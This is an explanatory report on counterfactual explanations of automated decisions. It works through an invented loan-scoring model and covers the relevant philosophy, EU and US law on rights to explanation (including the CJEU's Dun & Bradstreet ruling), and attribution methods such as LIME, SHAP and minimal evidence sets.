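# Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions: how algorithms find the changes that would have altered an outcome

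## What a counterfactual explanation says

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes changes to the input values that would have led the system to decide differently. Suppose a bank uses a computer model to decide on loans, and it refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, has been in her job for 2 years, owes £12,000 and missed 1 payment in the past year. One true counterfactual explanation of the refusal is that the bank would have approved the loan if her income had been £56,000 and everything else had been the same.

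The bank and the applicant are invented, but there is a lot of research on such statements. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) tabulates more than fifty technical papers, most of which offer a method for finding such explanations.

### The model and its decision boundary

A decision model is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a number. The facts are the model's inputs, or variables (the technical literature says "features"), and the number is the score. The invented bank uses this rule, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

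score = 0.05 × income + 0.1 × years in job − 0.1 × debt − 0.8 × missed payments in the past year − 1

The multipliers are called weights. A bank would normally get them by training, where a program adjusts the weights until the scores fit the records of past loans as closely as possible. The bank also picks a threshold, here 0, and approves every application that scores 0 or above. The applicant scores 1.5 + 0.2 − 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = −1.3, so the bank refused her. Raising her income to 56 adds 26 × 0.05 = 1.3, which brings her score to exactly 0.

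The decision boundary is the set of inputs that score exactly 0. If the applicant's 2 years in the job and 1 missed payment stay fixed, the boundary is a straight line across income and debt. Points on it include an income of 56 with a debt of 12, an income of 40 with a debt of 4, and an income of 32 with no debt. A counterfactual explanation gives a point on that line or on the side where the application is approved.

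Anyone who has this formula can see that an extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05, whoever the applicant is. Inputs have no such fixed effect in a neural network, a model that passes them through layers of small calculations, so that the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) reports 941 weights in a small network that predicts law students' grades from three inputs. The deep networks of the time already had more than ten million parameters, and a bank could print all of them without helping the applicant understand the decision.

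She also cannot safely generalise from a single explanation of such a model. In an interview with the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt described a person who is refused with an income of £30,000 and learns that £35,000 would have been enough. He assumes that any income above £35,000 is safe, but is then refused above £40,000 because his tax bracket has changed. A counterfactual explanation gives the outcome for only one alternative set of inputs. In the linear loan model an income of 60 would also be enough, but an applicant who has seen only the sentence about 56 cannot know that.

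### The 2017 definition

Wachter and colleagues wrote during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because variables V had the values (v₁, v₂, …), and that it would have returned score p′ if V had instead had the values (v₁′, v₂′, …), with all other variables constant. For the loan applicant, V is income, and raising it from 30 to 56 moves the score from −1.3 to 0. They say an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible, and they supply a formula that a computer can minimise to find one.

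The form of a counterfactual explanation comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person S knows that p only if S would not believe p if p were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to say that q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p if q were false. Their definition replaces S with the model, p with the score and q with the input values.

They propose three aims for an explanation, all from the standpoint of the person whose data the system processes: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change for a better result under the current model. They argue that none of these depends on explaining the model's internal logic. The loan case supports this fairly well. The bank can give the applicant the sentence about income without revealing the model's weights. She learns that, given the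 rest of her record, she was £26,000 short. If she already earns £56,000, she has found an error and can contest the refusal; otherwise, she knows what income to aim for. Someone must still be able to run the model on altered inputs to find that sentence, so the claim is only about what the applicant needs to know.

It is less clear how far this amounts to understanding, and Wachter, Russell and Mittelstadt describe it somewhat differently. In the Oxford Internet Institute interview, Wachter said that counterfactuals explain what happened and not why. Russell called them a major step towards answering "why" because they name the external facts behind a decision, and he doubted that anyone could do much with an account of where the weights came from. Mittelstadt thought the answer depends on which "why" is being asked. Whether a bank should score people on missed payments at all is a question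 to settle when it designs the system, although a counterfactual may reveal an awkward answer.

Under this definition, a counterfactual explanation describes the model and not the world, which is easy to forget when it is written in plain English. Wachter and colleagues write that S's beliefs "need not reflect reality", and their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If you had been a Capricorn, I would have trusted you" could be true of someone who holds that belief, even though the belief is foolish. Similarly, the sentence about £56,000 is not evidence that people who earn £56,000 repay their loans.

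And many counterfactuals are true of one decision. Karimi and colleagues make this plain in symbols. Let h be a model that returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and let x be the person's actual inputs. The explanations are then all the plausible inputs x′ for which h(x′) ≠ h(x), which is a set and usually a big one. Here are a few candidates for the loan applicant:

| Changed inputs, all others as recorded | Score | Decision |
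|---|---|---|
| Income 56 | 0 | Approved |
| Years in job 15 | 0 | Approved |
| Income 40, missed payments 0 | 0 | Approved |
| Debt 7, missed payments 0 | 0 | Approved |
| Debt 0 | −0.1 | Refused |

The bottom row is not a counterfactual explanation, since clearing the whole debt still leaves her just short. The other rows are all equally true, so an applicant who receives only one of them gets only part of the explanation. The sentence about income, for example, does not mention the missed payment, which took 0.8 off her score. Wachter and colleagues apply this point to sensitive variables such as race. A counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They also point out that a single explanation might cite only facts the person cannot change, even when facts the person can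 change would explain the decision equally well. They therefore propose giving several different explanations.

### Lewis, Pearl and changed inputs

The word "counterfactual" had a long career before anyone applied it to loan models, and two of its older senses still cause confusion.

Philosophers want to know what makes a sentence of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened" true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019), the most popular answer took shape around 1970 in the work of David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker and others. Roughly, the sentence is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in all those that otherwise most resemble the actual world. Whether it is true therefore depends heavily on how resemblance is judged. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with the case of Richard Nixon and the nuclear button. Most people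 accept that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so ordinary similarity gives the wrong answer. Lewis replied with a ranked list of the respects in which worlds have to match, and critics found counterexamples to that too.

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a structural causal model rather than from similarity. The model is a set of equations stating how each variable depends on its causes. To evaluate "had X been x", Pearl replaces the equation for X with the constant x and solves the remaining equations. The calculation has three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction. Suppose, for illustration, that income affects debt through the equation debt = 0.2 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects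 a person's borrowing. Abduction recovers u from the known facts: 12 = 6 + u, so u = 6. Action sets income to 56. Prediction works out the consequences: debt rises to 11.2 + 6 = 17.2, and the score comes to −0.52. If that equation held, the statement "the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant earned £56,000" would be false in Pearl's sense.

The sentence that opened this account is still true, because it is about a change to the model's inputs. If we change income from 30 to 56, leave debt at 12, and run the model again, it returns 0. Wachter and colleagues liken their method more to Pearl's surgery on equations than to Lewis's possible worlds, but they assume no causal structure among the inputs. They argue that causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person, and that causal links between inputs don't matter when people use an explanation to check their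 data for mistakes. The second reason seems right to me, but only for that use. If a clerk typed 30 where the payslip had 56, correcting the entry does not increase the applicant's debt.

Counterfactual explanations borrow the phrase "closest possible world" from Lewis but use closeness differently. In Lewis's theory, the speaker supplies the "if", and closeness helps determine whether the "then" is true. A refused applicant starts with the "then", an approval, and closeness determines which "if" to report. Running the model shows whether the resulting sentence is true, so the old difficulties about similarity cannot make the explanation false, though they still affect the choice among the many true ones.

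Computer scientists were using counterfactuals in the changed-input sense before they had this vocabulary. Wachter and colleagues find the pattern in early expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules. One such system explained its recommendation of a tax cut by listing high inflation and a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues rewrite this explanation as two counterfactuals, one of which is that the system would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) is the closest precursor. It deals with models that sort documents by the words in them, where the variables can number tens of thousands or more, and explains a classification with a minimal set of words whose removal changes it. If a model flags a web page as unsuitable for advertising, the explanation is the few words without which it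 would not have flagged the page. This method comes first in Karimi and colleagues' chronological table. It has no obvious extension to a variable such as income, which a person cannot simply delete, and Wachter and colleagues note that it does not cover adding words.

### Explanation and recourse

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain the decision they want through actions open to them. Writers often treat it as the same thing as explanation, which is harmless in easy cases. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a candidate rejected by an automated hiring system who would have got an interview if their CV had also included Python. The paper counts this explanation as recourse too, because anyone can start learning a programming language. It contrasts the explanation with a feature attribution, which would only rank the entries on the CV by how much they contributed to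 the result. Even in this easy case, though, the explanation is about the CV, so adding the word "Python" would change the model's output whether or not the candidate had learned the language.

Karimi and colleagues separate the two ideas by the question each one answers. Their example is a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank turns her down for a mortgage. The answer to why she was turned down is a profile that would have got the loan, and the answer to what she can do is a set of actions that would give her that profile. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to, "but not how to get there".

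A true counterfactual explanation can be good advice for one way of making the change and bad advice for another, because actions have side effects. If the loan applicant reaches £56,000 through a rise from her present employer, her other inputs can stay as they were and the bank approves the loan. If she reaches it by moving to a new employer, her years in the job drop from 2 to 0, her score is −0.2, and the bank refuses her again. In the new job, she would have needed £60,000.

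An explanation also takes less knowledge to produce than a recommendation. It requires only the relation between the model's inputs and its output, which anyone who can run the model can probe. A recommendation also requires knowledge of how the inputs affect one another in the real world, and Karimi and colleagues stress that observational data alone cannot establish this. That probably explains why, by their count, the great majority of methods up to 2020 produced explanations and left readers to work out what to do. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help people act as well as understand, but a list of input changes is least reliable for their third aim, helping people change a future decision.

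Producing a counterfactual explanation requires settling its purpose and legal setting, choosing the variables it may mention, defining the smallest change and searching for it, and then checking that a person can act on the result and that it will still hold later. The report then covers how the methods compare, the harder cases of images and text, how to present an explanation to the person affected, and how to use many explanations together to review a whole decision system.

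## What an explanation must achieve and what the law requires

The refused loan applicant already has four true counterfactual explanations, and which one she should be given depends on what she wants it for, not on anything in the model. She needs to see the variables that could be wrong or unlawful if she wants to contest the refusal, and changes she can make if she wants to get a loan next time. A reviewer judging the bank's lending as a whole needs evidence that no single explanation contains.

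### One refusal, three purposes

Suppose the applicant thinks the bank has her record wrong. It recorded a missed payment that she actually made on time, and it lists her debt as £12,000 when she has already repaid £5,000 of that. Correcting the missed payment alone raises her score from −1.3 to −0.5, and the bank would still refuse her. Correcting the debt as well brings the score to exactly 0. The explanation that helps her is therefore a debt of £7,000 and no missed payments. The part about missed payments would be useless as advice, since nobody can change whether last year's payment was made on time.

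She might also want to challenge a variable that the bank recorded correctly but had no right to use. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes a Finnish case in which a lender's system automatically rejected a man's loan application. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. These facts gave him grounds for complaint, even though they didn't show him anything he could do differently.

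If the record is right and the bank used nothing unlawful, the applicant will want to know how to get a different decision. An income of £56,000 would be enough, but knowing that is probably no use to her, since she earns £30,000. She would do better to wait a year without missing another payment and pay off £4,000 of her debt. The missed payment will then no longer fall within the past year, her time in the job will have risen to 3 years, and her score will be 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.8 − 0 − 1 = 0. If the bank still uses the same model, it will approve her.

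Under the bank's weights, one missed payment counts against an applicant as much as £16,000 less income or £8,000 more debt. A reviewer can tell whether that is justified only from the bank's repayment records, which show how often borrowers who miss one payment default. To learn whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances, the reviewer would have to compare many decisions. One applicant's explanation might prompt such a review, but it could not answer either question.

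These purposes can conflict, so it matters which one the law puts first. A bank that wants to help applicants might set its program to search only for changes they can make, but that setting would have hidden what the Finnish borrower needed to know.

### Whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation

The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

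That list does not include explanation. Explanation is mentioned in recital 71, part of the preamble, which judges use to interpret the articles but which is not binding by itself. Article 15(1)(h) separately lets people obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

Lawyers argued for years about what these provisions required. Sceptics pointed out that the preamble mentions an explanation but Article 22 does not. They read "the logic involved" as a general account of the system, which a company could write before anyone had applied. Their opponents replied that information is not meaningful to a refused person unless it helps her use her rights, and that she cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. On the sceptics' reading, the bank would only have to tell the loan applicant that it considers income, years in the job, debt and missed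 payments, while their opponents would also require it to explain why it refused her.

A second problem was who counts as making an automated decision. Credit agencies sell scores to lenders, so the agency can argue that it decides nothing and the lender can argue that an employee made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Dutch parliament, the court ruled that Article 22 applies when the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a human takes the final decision.

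### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU considered the dispute over explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. According to the judgment, the agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the operator had relied on.

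The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It then disclosed nothing further. When CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough.

CK took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over. The expert's list contained:

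- the personal data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the agency had assigned to her on each factor
- the intervals within which the agency treated different data as equal

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the agency would add a list of scores it had produced with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

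On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. According to the court, the main purpose is to let people express their point of view on the decision and contest it, which they cannot fully do without understanding the reasons for it.

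That ruling settles the old argument in favour of a right to explanation. In the court's view, an explanation is mainly for contesting a decision, and the judges did not ask for one that would help CK get a contract next time. A bank that tells a refused applicant only which habits to change gives her useful advice, but it doesn't help her contest the refusal.

The word "actually" matters too. If the operator acted on a different rating from the favourable score that the agency disclosed to CK, counterfactuals for the disclosed score could all be true without explaining the refusal. The CJEU left it to the Vienna court to establish whether there were two profiles. If there were, CK is entitled to see the one that the operator used, and the agency must explain how it arrived at that result.

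### Why an algorithm is not enough, and whether a counterfactual is

A company cannot meet the requirement by handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU adds that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used. The expert's list could still be useful to her lawyer, but the agency could not fulfil its duty just by sending it to her.

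It is less clear how this applies to a very simple model. The judges had complex formulas in mind, whereas the invented bank's rule has four multiplications and a constant, each of which the bank could explain in a sentence. Sending the applicant this rule with a short commentary might well satisfy the judges.

In paragraph 62, the judges describe a counterfactual explanation, although they do not use the term. They write that, for profiling like that in CK's case, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result.

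The judgment's wording permits this kind of explanation but does not require it. "Could" leaves the decision to the national court, and "inter alia" allows other kinds of explanation. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment, which answers the Vienna court's questions, does not mention varied data. The court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses the slightly more favourable wording that such information "could in particular be appropriate", but the release is an unofficial document for the media and is not binding.

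One counterfactual would also probably not be enough. The sentence about £56,000 leaves out the applicant's debt and her missed payment, and the preceding paragraph of the judgment requires that she be able to understand which data the bank used. The bank could list her recorded data and add several counterfactuals, including some that change facts she cannot alter. The list would also help her check whether her data are correct, but the judges point out that her right to do so comes from another part of Article 15, so she should ask for a copy of the data as well as the explanation.

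"A different result" is ambiguous when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. Dun & Bradstreet can work out how CK's score would have changed if her data had been different. It would also need to know the operator's threshold to work out when the refusal would have become an acceptance. The judgment does not specify which result the explanation has to cover, the score or the decision.

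### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a valuable model. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests have to be weighed case by case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must therefore give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the company, weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, which can be all or part of the information but should not be nothing.

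A counterfactual can help a bank keep its model secret, since it reveals one point across the decision boundary and none of the weights. But if an applicant needs three counterfactuals to see how the bank used her data, the bank would have to show why the second and third would expose a real secret before withholding them.

### The Dutch draft guidance

Now that the right to an explanation is established, the debate has moved to how much an explanation must contain. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), attempted one of the more detailed answers in a 31-page draft published in April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 26 May. The AP planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's workshop notice,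 *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The discussion below describes the draft.

The AP distinguishes a general explanation from a specific one. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation should always provide the general explanation without being asked, usually before it makes a decision. This explanation covers the categories of data and the overall weight of the factors. The specific explanation is for people who ask, and covers the data that counted in their case, the essential elements of the algorithm (such as the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores), and how the data relate to the decision.

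For the loan applicant, a specific explanation of this kind might read, "Your income added 1.5 to your score and your years in the job added 0.2. Your debt took off 1.2 and your missed payment took off 0.8. After a fixed deduction of 1, your score was −1.3, and we approve applications that score 0 or more." This gives her more information than the sentence about £56,000. It would help her to contest the decision, because she can see how much the disputed payment lowered her score.

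The organisation has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the case is complex. This helps only people who know they can ask. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five of the 1,480 Dutch residents in an AP survey did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions about them.

How much an organisation can explain depends on its model, and the AP places models on a spectrum from easy to hard to explain. Small sets of rules, small decision trees and simple formulas are at the easy end. The AP's example is a formula for house prices in Groningen that starts at €100,000 and adds €5,000 for each square metre. The invented loan model also belongs at this end. The middle of the spectrum contains larger models that an organisation can make partly transparent with additional techniques. The AP discusses two such techniques: feature attribution, which ranks the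 variables by their contribution, and counterfactual explanation.

The AP does not think either is enough. It cites an interdisciplinary study that tested such techniques against the GDPR and found that none yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to exercise control over it. Organisations may therefore have to add information of their own. For opaque models, the AP sees no technique that explains an automated decision sufficiently. Digital Policy Alert gives large neural networks as an example. Before deploying such a model, an organisation has to work out whether it can meet its duty to explain at all.

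This conflicts with the view of Wachter and colleagues that an explanation can do without the model's internal logic. If they are right, a bank with a huge neural network can explain a refusal about as well as a bank with a four-term formula. The AP's position implies that it often can't. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment partly supports both views. In paragraph 62, the court accepts information about how different data would have changed the result, which can be supplied for any model. But its formal ruling requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and one altered set of inputs does not describe those. The AP's reading fits the purpose that the court put first, which is to help people contest decisions. A person contesting a refusal needs to know what the system did with her data, and a single counterfactual gives her only a small part of that. The courts have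 not yet decided whether several counterfactuals, together with her data and some account of the factors, would be enough for a neural network.

The AP also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model why it gave its answer. According to PPC Land, the authority's reason is that a language model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. If someone asks for the square root of 9, the model may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. This correctly justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. If a bank let a language model decide on loans, the model could produce an equally plausible paragraph about the applicant's debt, whether or not the debt had affected the decision.

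The draft also advises against words such as "may", "could" and "possibly", following an Amsterdam court that found them too unclear for an explanation. This advice suits a counterfactual about a past decision, which can say definitely that the model would have approved the loan with these inputs. It works less well for guidance on a future application, because the bank may have changed its model by then.

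The AP takes the same position as the CJEU on trade secrets, and it applies the same approach to the risk that applicants will game the system. An organisation may leave something out of an explanation only if it has a concrete reason, not just a general worry. It must still explain as much as it can, and tell the person that the explanation is limited and why.

The GDPR's provisions on automated decisions would change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission has proposed. The Dutch government has warned that some of the amendments go beyond streamlining, according to PPC Land. A document published by the Staten-Generaal (2026) in May records that experts singled out the changed safeguards on automated decisions as one of the more far-reaching proposals.

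### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so the right can apply to a bank's loan decisions when they are based on such a system's output.

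Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR does not, because the decision need not be solely automated. If a loan officer weighs the model's score against other evidence and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but could have one under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it supplements the GDPR. It does not mention counterfactuals, and its phrase "the main elements of the decision" sounds closer to a list of the factors that mattered than to a list of changes that would have helped.

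The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is unclear. The Act was to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, gives December 2027 as the start of one of these duties, a test that certain organisations must carry out before using such a system. The duties are in Chapter III of the Act and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so postponing them does not obviously postpone the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III. An applicant who is refused in the meantime would be safer relying on the GDPR.

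### Reasons notices in the United States

American law has required lenders to explain refusals for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. It also allows the lender to name a factor without describing how or why it counted against her.

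The commentary offers lenders who use a scoring system a way to choose the reasons. The lender takes the applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark and works out how many points they received on average for each factor. It then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest short. Suppose applicants who only just passed at the invented bank had, on average, an income of 36, 4 years in the job, a debt of 10 and 0.2 missed payments:

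| Factor | Average points, applicants who just passed | Refused applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −0.16 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Years in job | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Debt | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

The notice would list the missed payment first and income second. That helps her if the payment record is wrong, but it is a poor guide to getting the loan. The bank would still have refused her without the missed payment, and the notice does not state how much more income she would have needed. The method can also point to different variables than a counterfactual would, because it compares her with other applicants rather than with an altered version of herself.

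The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, wrote in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific reasons. The agency has since withdrawn much of its guidance on consumer finance. The duty does not depend on that guidance, because it comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which requires a counterfactual.

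Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required more, and it covered more than credit. After an adverse decision, a company would have had to state the principal reasons, how far the AI system had contributed and what kinds of data it had used. It would also have had to offer the person a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. The state replaced the act in 2026, so its list of duties is not a reliable guide to current Colorado law, though it is a useful model of a fuller reasons notice.

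## Choosing the variables an explanation may use

A reasons notice and a counterfactual both have to name variables, but an applicant often wouldn't recognise the ones in a bank's database. The invented loan model has four inputs with plain names, but in a real system, programmers have usually split, rescaled and combined the data before the model receives it. Someone then has to translate the result back into explainable variables, meaning ones the person affected can recognise, check and relate to her own situation.

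### From input columns to explainable variables

Suppose the bank also recorded whether each applicant owns her home, rents it or has some other arrangement. Most models accept only numbers, so a programmer would replace this entry with three columns, each containing 1 or 0. The explanation should treat the three columns as one variable. Otherwise, a program searching for a change might set "own" to 1 and leave "rent" at 1, a combination no applicant can have. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) prevents this with a rule that exactly one of the columns must equal 1.

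Programmers also rescale inputs so that large numbers don't outweigh small ones. If the bank subtracted 40 from every income and divided by 10, the model would receive −1 instead of 30, and the sentence about £56,000 would read "if your income had been 1.6". The program has to convert such values back to the original units before it displays the explanation.

Lenders often use the ratio of debt to income, which is 0.4 for the loan applicant. She could reach 0.2 by cutting her debt to £6,000 or by raising her income to £60,000, so the explanation should name debt and income, and the program should recalculate the ratio from them. If a model uses both income and the ratio, a program that changes only one of them will produce contradictory figures.

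In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) show what happens without this translation. They trained a model on data from Lending Club, an American lending platform, and listed all six explanations their method could find for a simulated refusal. Two differed only in whether they raised the top or the bottom of the applicant's range on FICO, an American credit score. To the applicant, these are the same explanation. Another combined a higher income with a lower monthly instalment and left the amount borrowed unchanged. But every loan in the sample ran for three years at 13% interest, so the instalment could fall only if the applicant borrowed less. The list accurately described what drove the model, but it needed editing before anyone could use it as advice.

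### Marking what a person can change

The next step is to mark each explainable variable according to how the person could change it:

| Mark | Example |
|---|---|
| Immutable | Place of birth |
| Changeable in one direction | Highest qualification, which can only rise |
| Changeable only through others | Debt-to-income ratio |
| Free within limits | Income, debt |

Cheon and colleagues turn such marks into constraints that a program can apply. They write the result of an action as x′ = x + v + z(v), where x is the person's data, v is the change she makes to one variable and z(v) is the resulting change to the others. In their example, someone's account history cannot grow by five years unless the person also gets five years older.

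Two of the four inputs in the loan model, years in the job and missed payments, can improve only with time. A program that lets them change freely and independently might recommend that the applicant immediately remove last year's missed payment.

The bank should use the marks showing which variables are immutable to guide its search for advice, but it shouldn't delete those variables from the list, because people like the Finnish borrower need to see them.

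In images and text, a single pixel or word fragment means little to people, so some methods learn larger visual or textual concepts and use those as variables instead.

### Ranking variables by their contribution

A model may still have dozens of explainable variables, too many to list in a letter. Lenders usually shorten the list with a feature attribution method such as LIME or SHAP.

LIME, which dates from 2016, replaces the model with a simple equation, called a local surrogate, that is roughly right for people like the applicant. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) describes its four steps. The program invents many artificial applicants, runs the model on each, gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant, and fits a linear equation to the results. The coefficients of this equation are the explanation. Each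 artificial applicant's weight is √exp(−d²/w²), where d is the distance from the real applicant and w is a chosen width. With a width of 2, an artificial applicant at distance 2 has a weight of 0.61 and one at distance 4 has a weight of 0.14. By default, LIME also sorts numbers into ranges, so the equation may contain "income between 25 and 35" instead of income itself.

The surrogate can be badly wrong without any warning. When White and d'Avila Garcez checked an example from LIME's online tutorial, the surrogate's output differed from the model's probability by more than 0.4 in about a fifth of the explanations.

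SHAP simplifies the inputs further by treating each of the applicant's values as either known or unknown. It starts from the model's average output, reveals her values one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages them over all possible orders, or over a sample when there are too many. The result approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

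In the loan model the order makes no difference, because each input has a fixed effect. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40, 5 years in the job, a debt of 8 and no missed payments, and so scores 0.7:

| Variable | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Income | 40 | 30 | −0.5 |
| Debt | 8 | 12 | −0.4 |
| Years in job | 5 | 2 | −0.3 |

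The contributions add up to −2, which is the gap between 0.7 and −1.3. The missed payment ranks first, but removing it would raise her score only to −0.5.

Lenders turn such a ranking into reason codes, short standard phrases for the variables at the top of the list. Cheon and colleagues report that American lenders typically use SHAP or LIME to choose them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that the much older commentary on Regulation B offers a second way to choose reasons, which is to compare the refused applicant with the average of all applicants instead of those who only just passed. For the loan model, this gives exactly the contributions in the table. Debt now ranks above years in the job, whereas the two tied when she was compared with applicants who only just passed. The reasons in the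 letter therefore depend partly on whom the bank compares her with.

### Minimal evidence sets

Fernández-Loría and colleagues object that attribution methods explain the score when people want to know about the decision. They give an example with three variables, A, B and C, each equal to 1:

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC

The decision is yes if the score is at least 1. The score is 22, and SHAP assigns 6 to A, 6 to B and 10 to C. But C cannot affect the decision, because without C the score would be 2, which is still enough for a yes, and C adds nothing when A and B are both absent.

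Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, which is better. But a system with the score A × B gets the same values. Removing either A or B would change that system's decision, while the original system's decision would change only if both were removed. A refused applicant can't tell from the values which of these is true, and that is what they most need to know.

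Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain a decision with a set of inputs that changes the decision if the whole set is removed, but not if only part of it is. This extends the method that Martens and Provost devised for words in documents. To cover variables such as income, they define removing an input as treating its value as missing. In their studies, they replace a missing number with the average and a missing category with the most common one.

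If we use the average applicant's values as replacements, the loan refusal has two minimal evidence sets. One contains the missed payment and income, because replacing both brings the score to exactly 0. The other contains the missed payment, debt and years in the job, which brings it to 0.2. Both sets include the missed payment, so this method does justify mentioning it, though never alone. But neither set shows that an income of £56,000 would have been enough without any other change, because the method only replaces her income with the average of £40,000. An evidence set identifies the parts of her record that held her back relative to a chosen standard, but it doesn't list every change that would have led to approval.

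The Lending Club study contains a similar case with real data. Two refused loans had similar SHAP weights, but one had 6 evidence sets and the other had 15. The only set they shared was that the loan was too large. For the second loan, either a smaller amount or a higher income would have been enough. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues made the simulated lender slightly stricter, the applicant needed both changes. SHAP, restricted to those two variables, gave each a weight of 0.5 under both the original and the stricter lender.

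Evidence sets can also be quicker to find than SHAP weights when there are thousands of variables. In another study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used Likes on 10,822 Facebook pages to predict which users were over 50. The model wrongly classified a 34-year-old who had Liked 64 of the pages as over 50. They ran SHAP five times to find the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's was in the top three every time. The top pages became stable once SHAP used eight times as many samples, which took 21 seconds. The search for evidence sets took a tenth of a second and found five pages. Removing the user's Like from any one of them would have changed the decision. The comparison favors their method because SHAP estimates a weight for every page, while the search can stop after a few sets. Finding every evidence set can be impractical because the number of possible sets grows exponentially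 with the number of variables.

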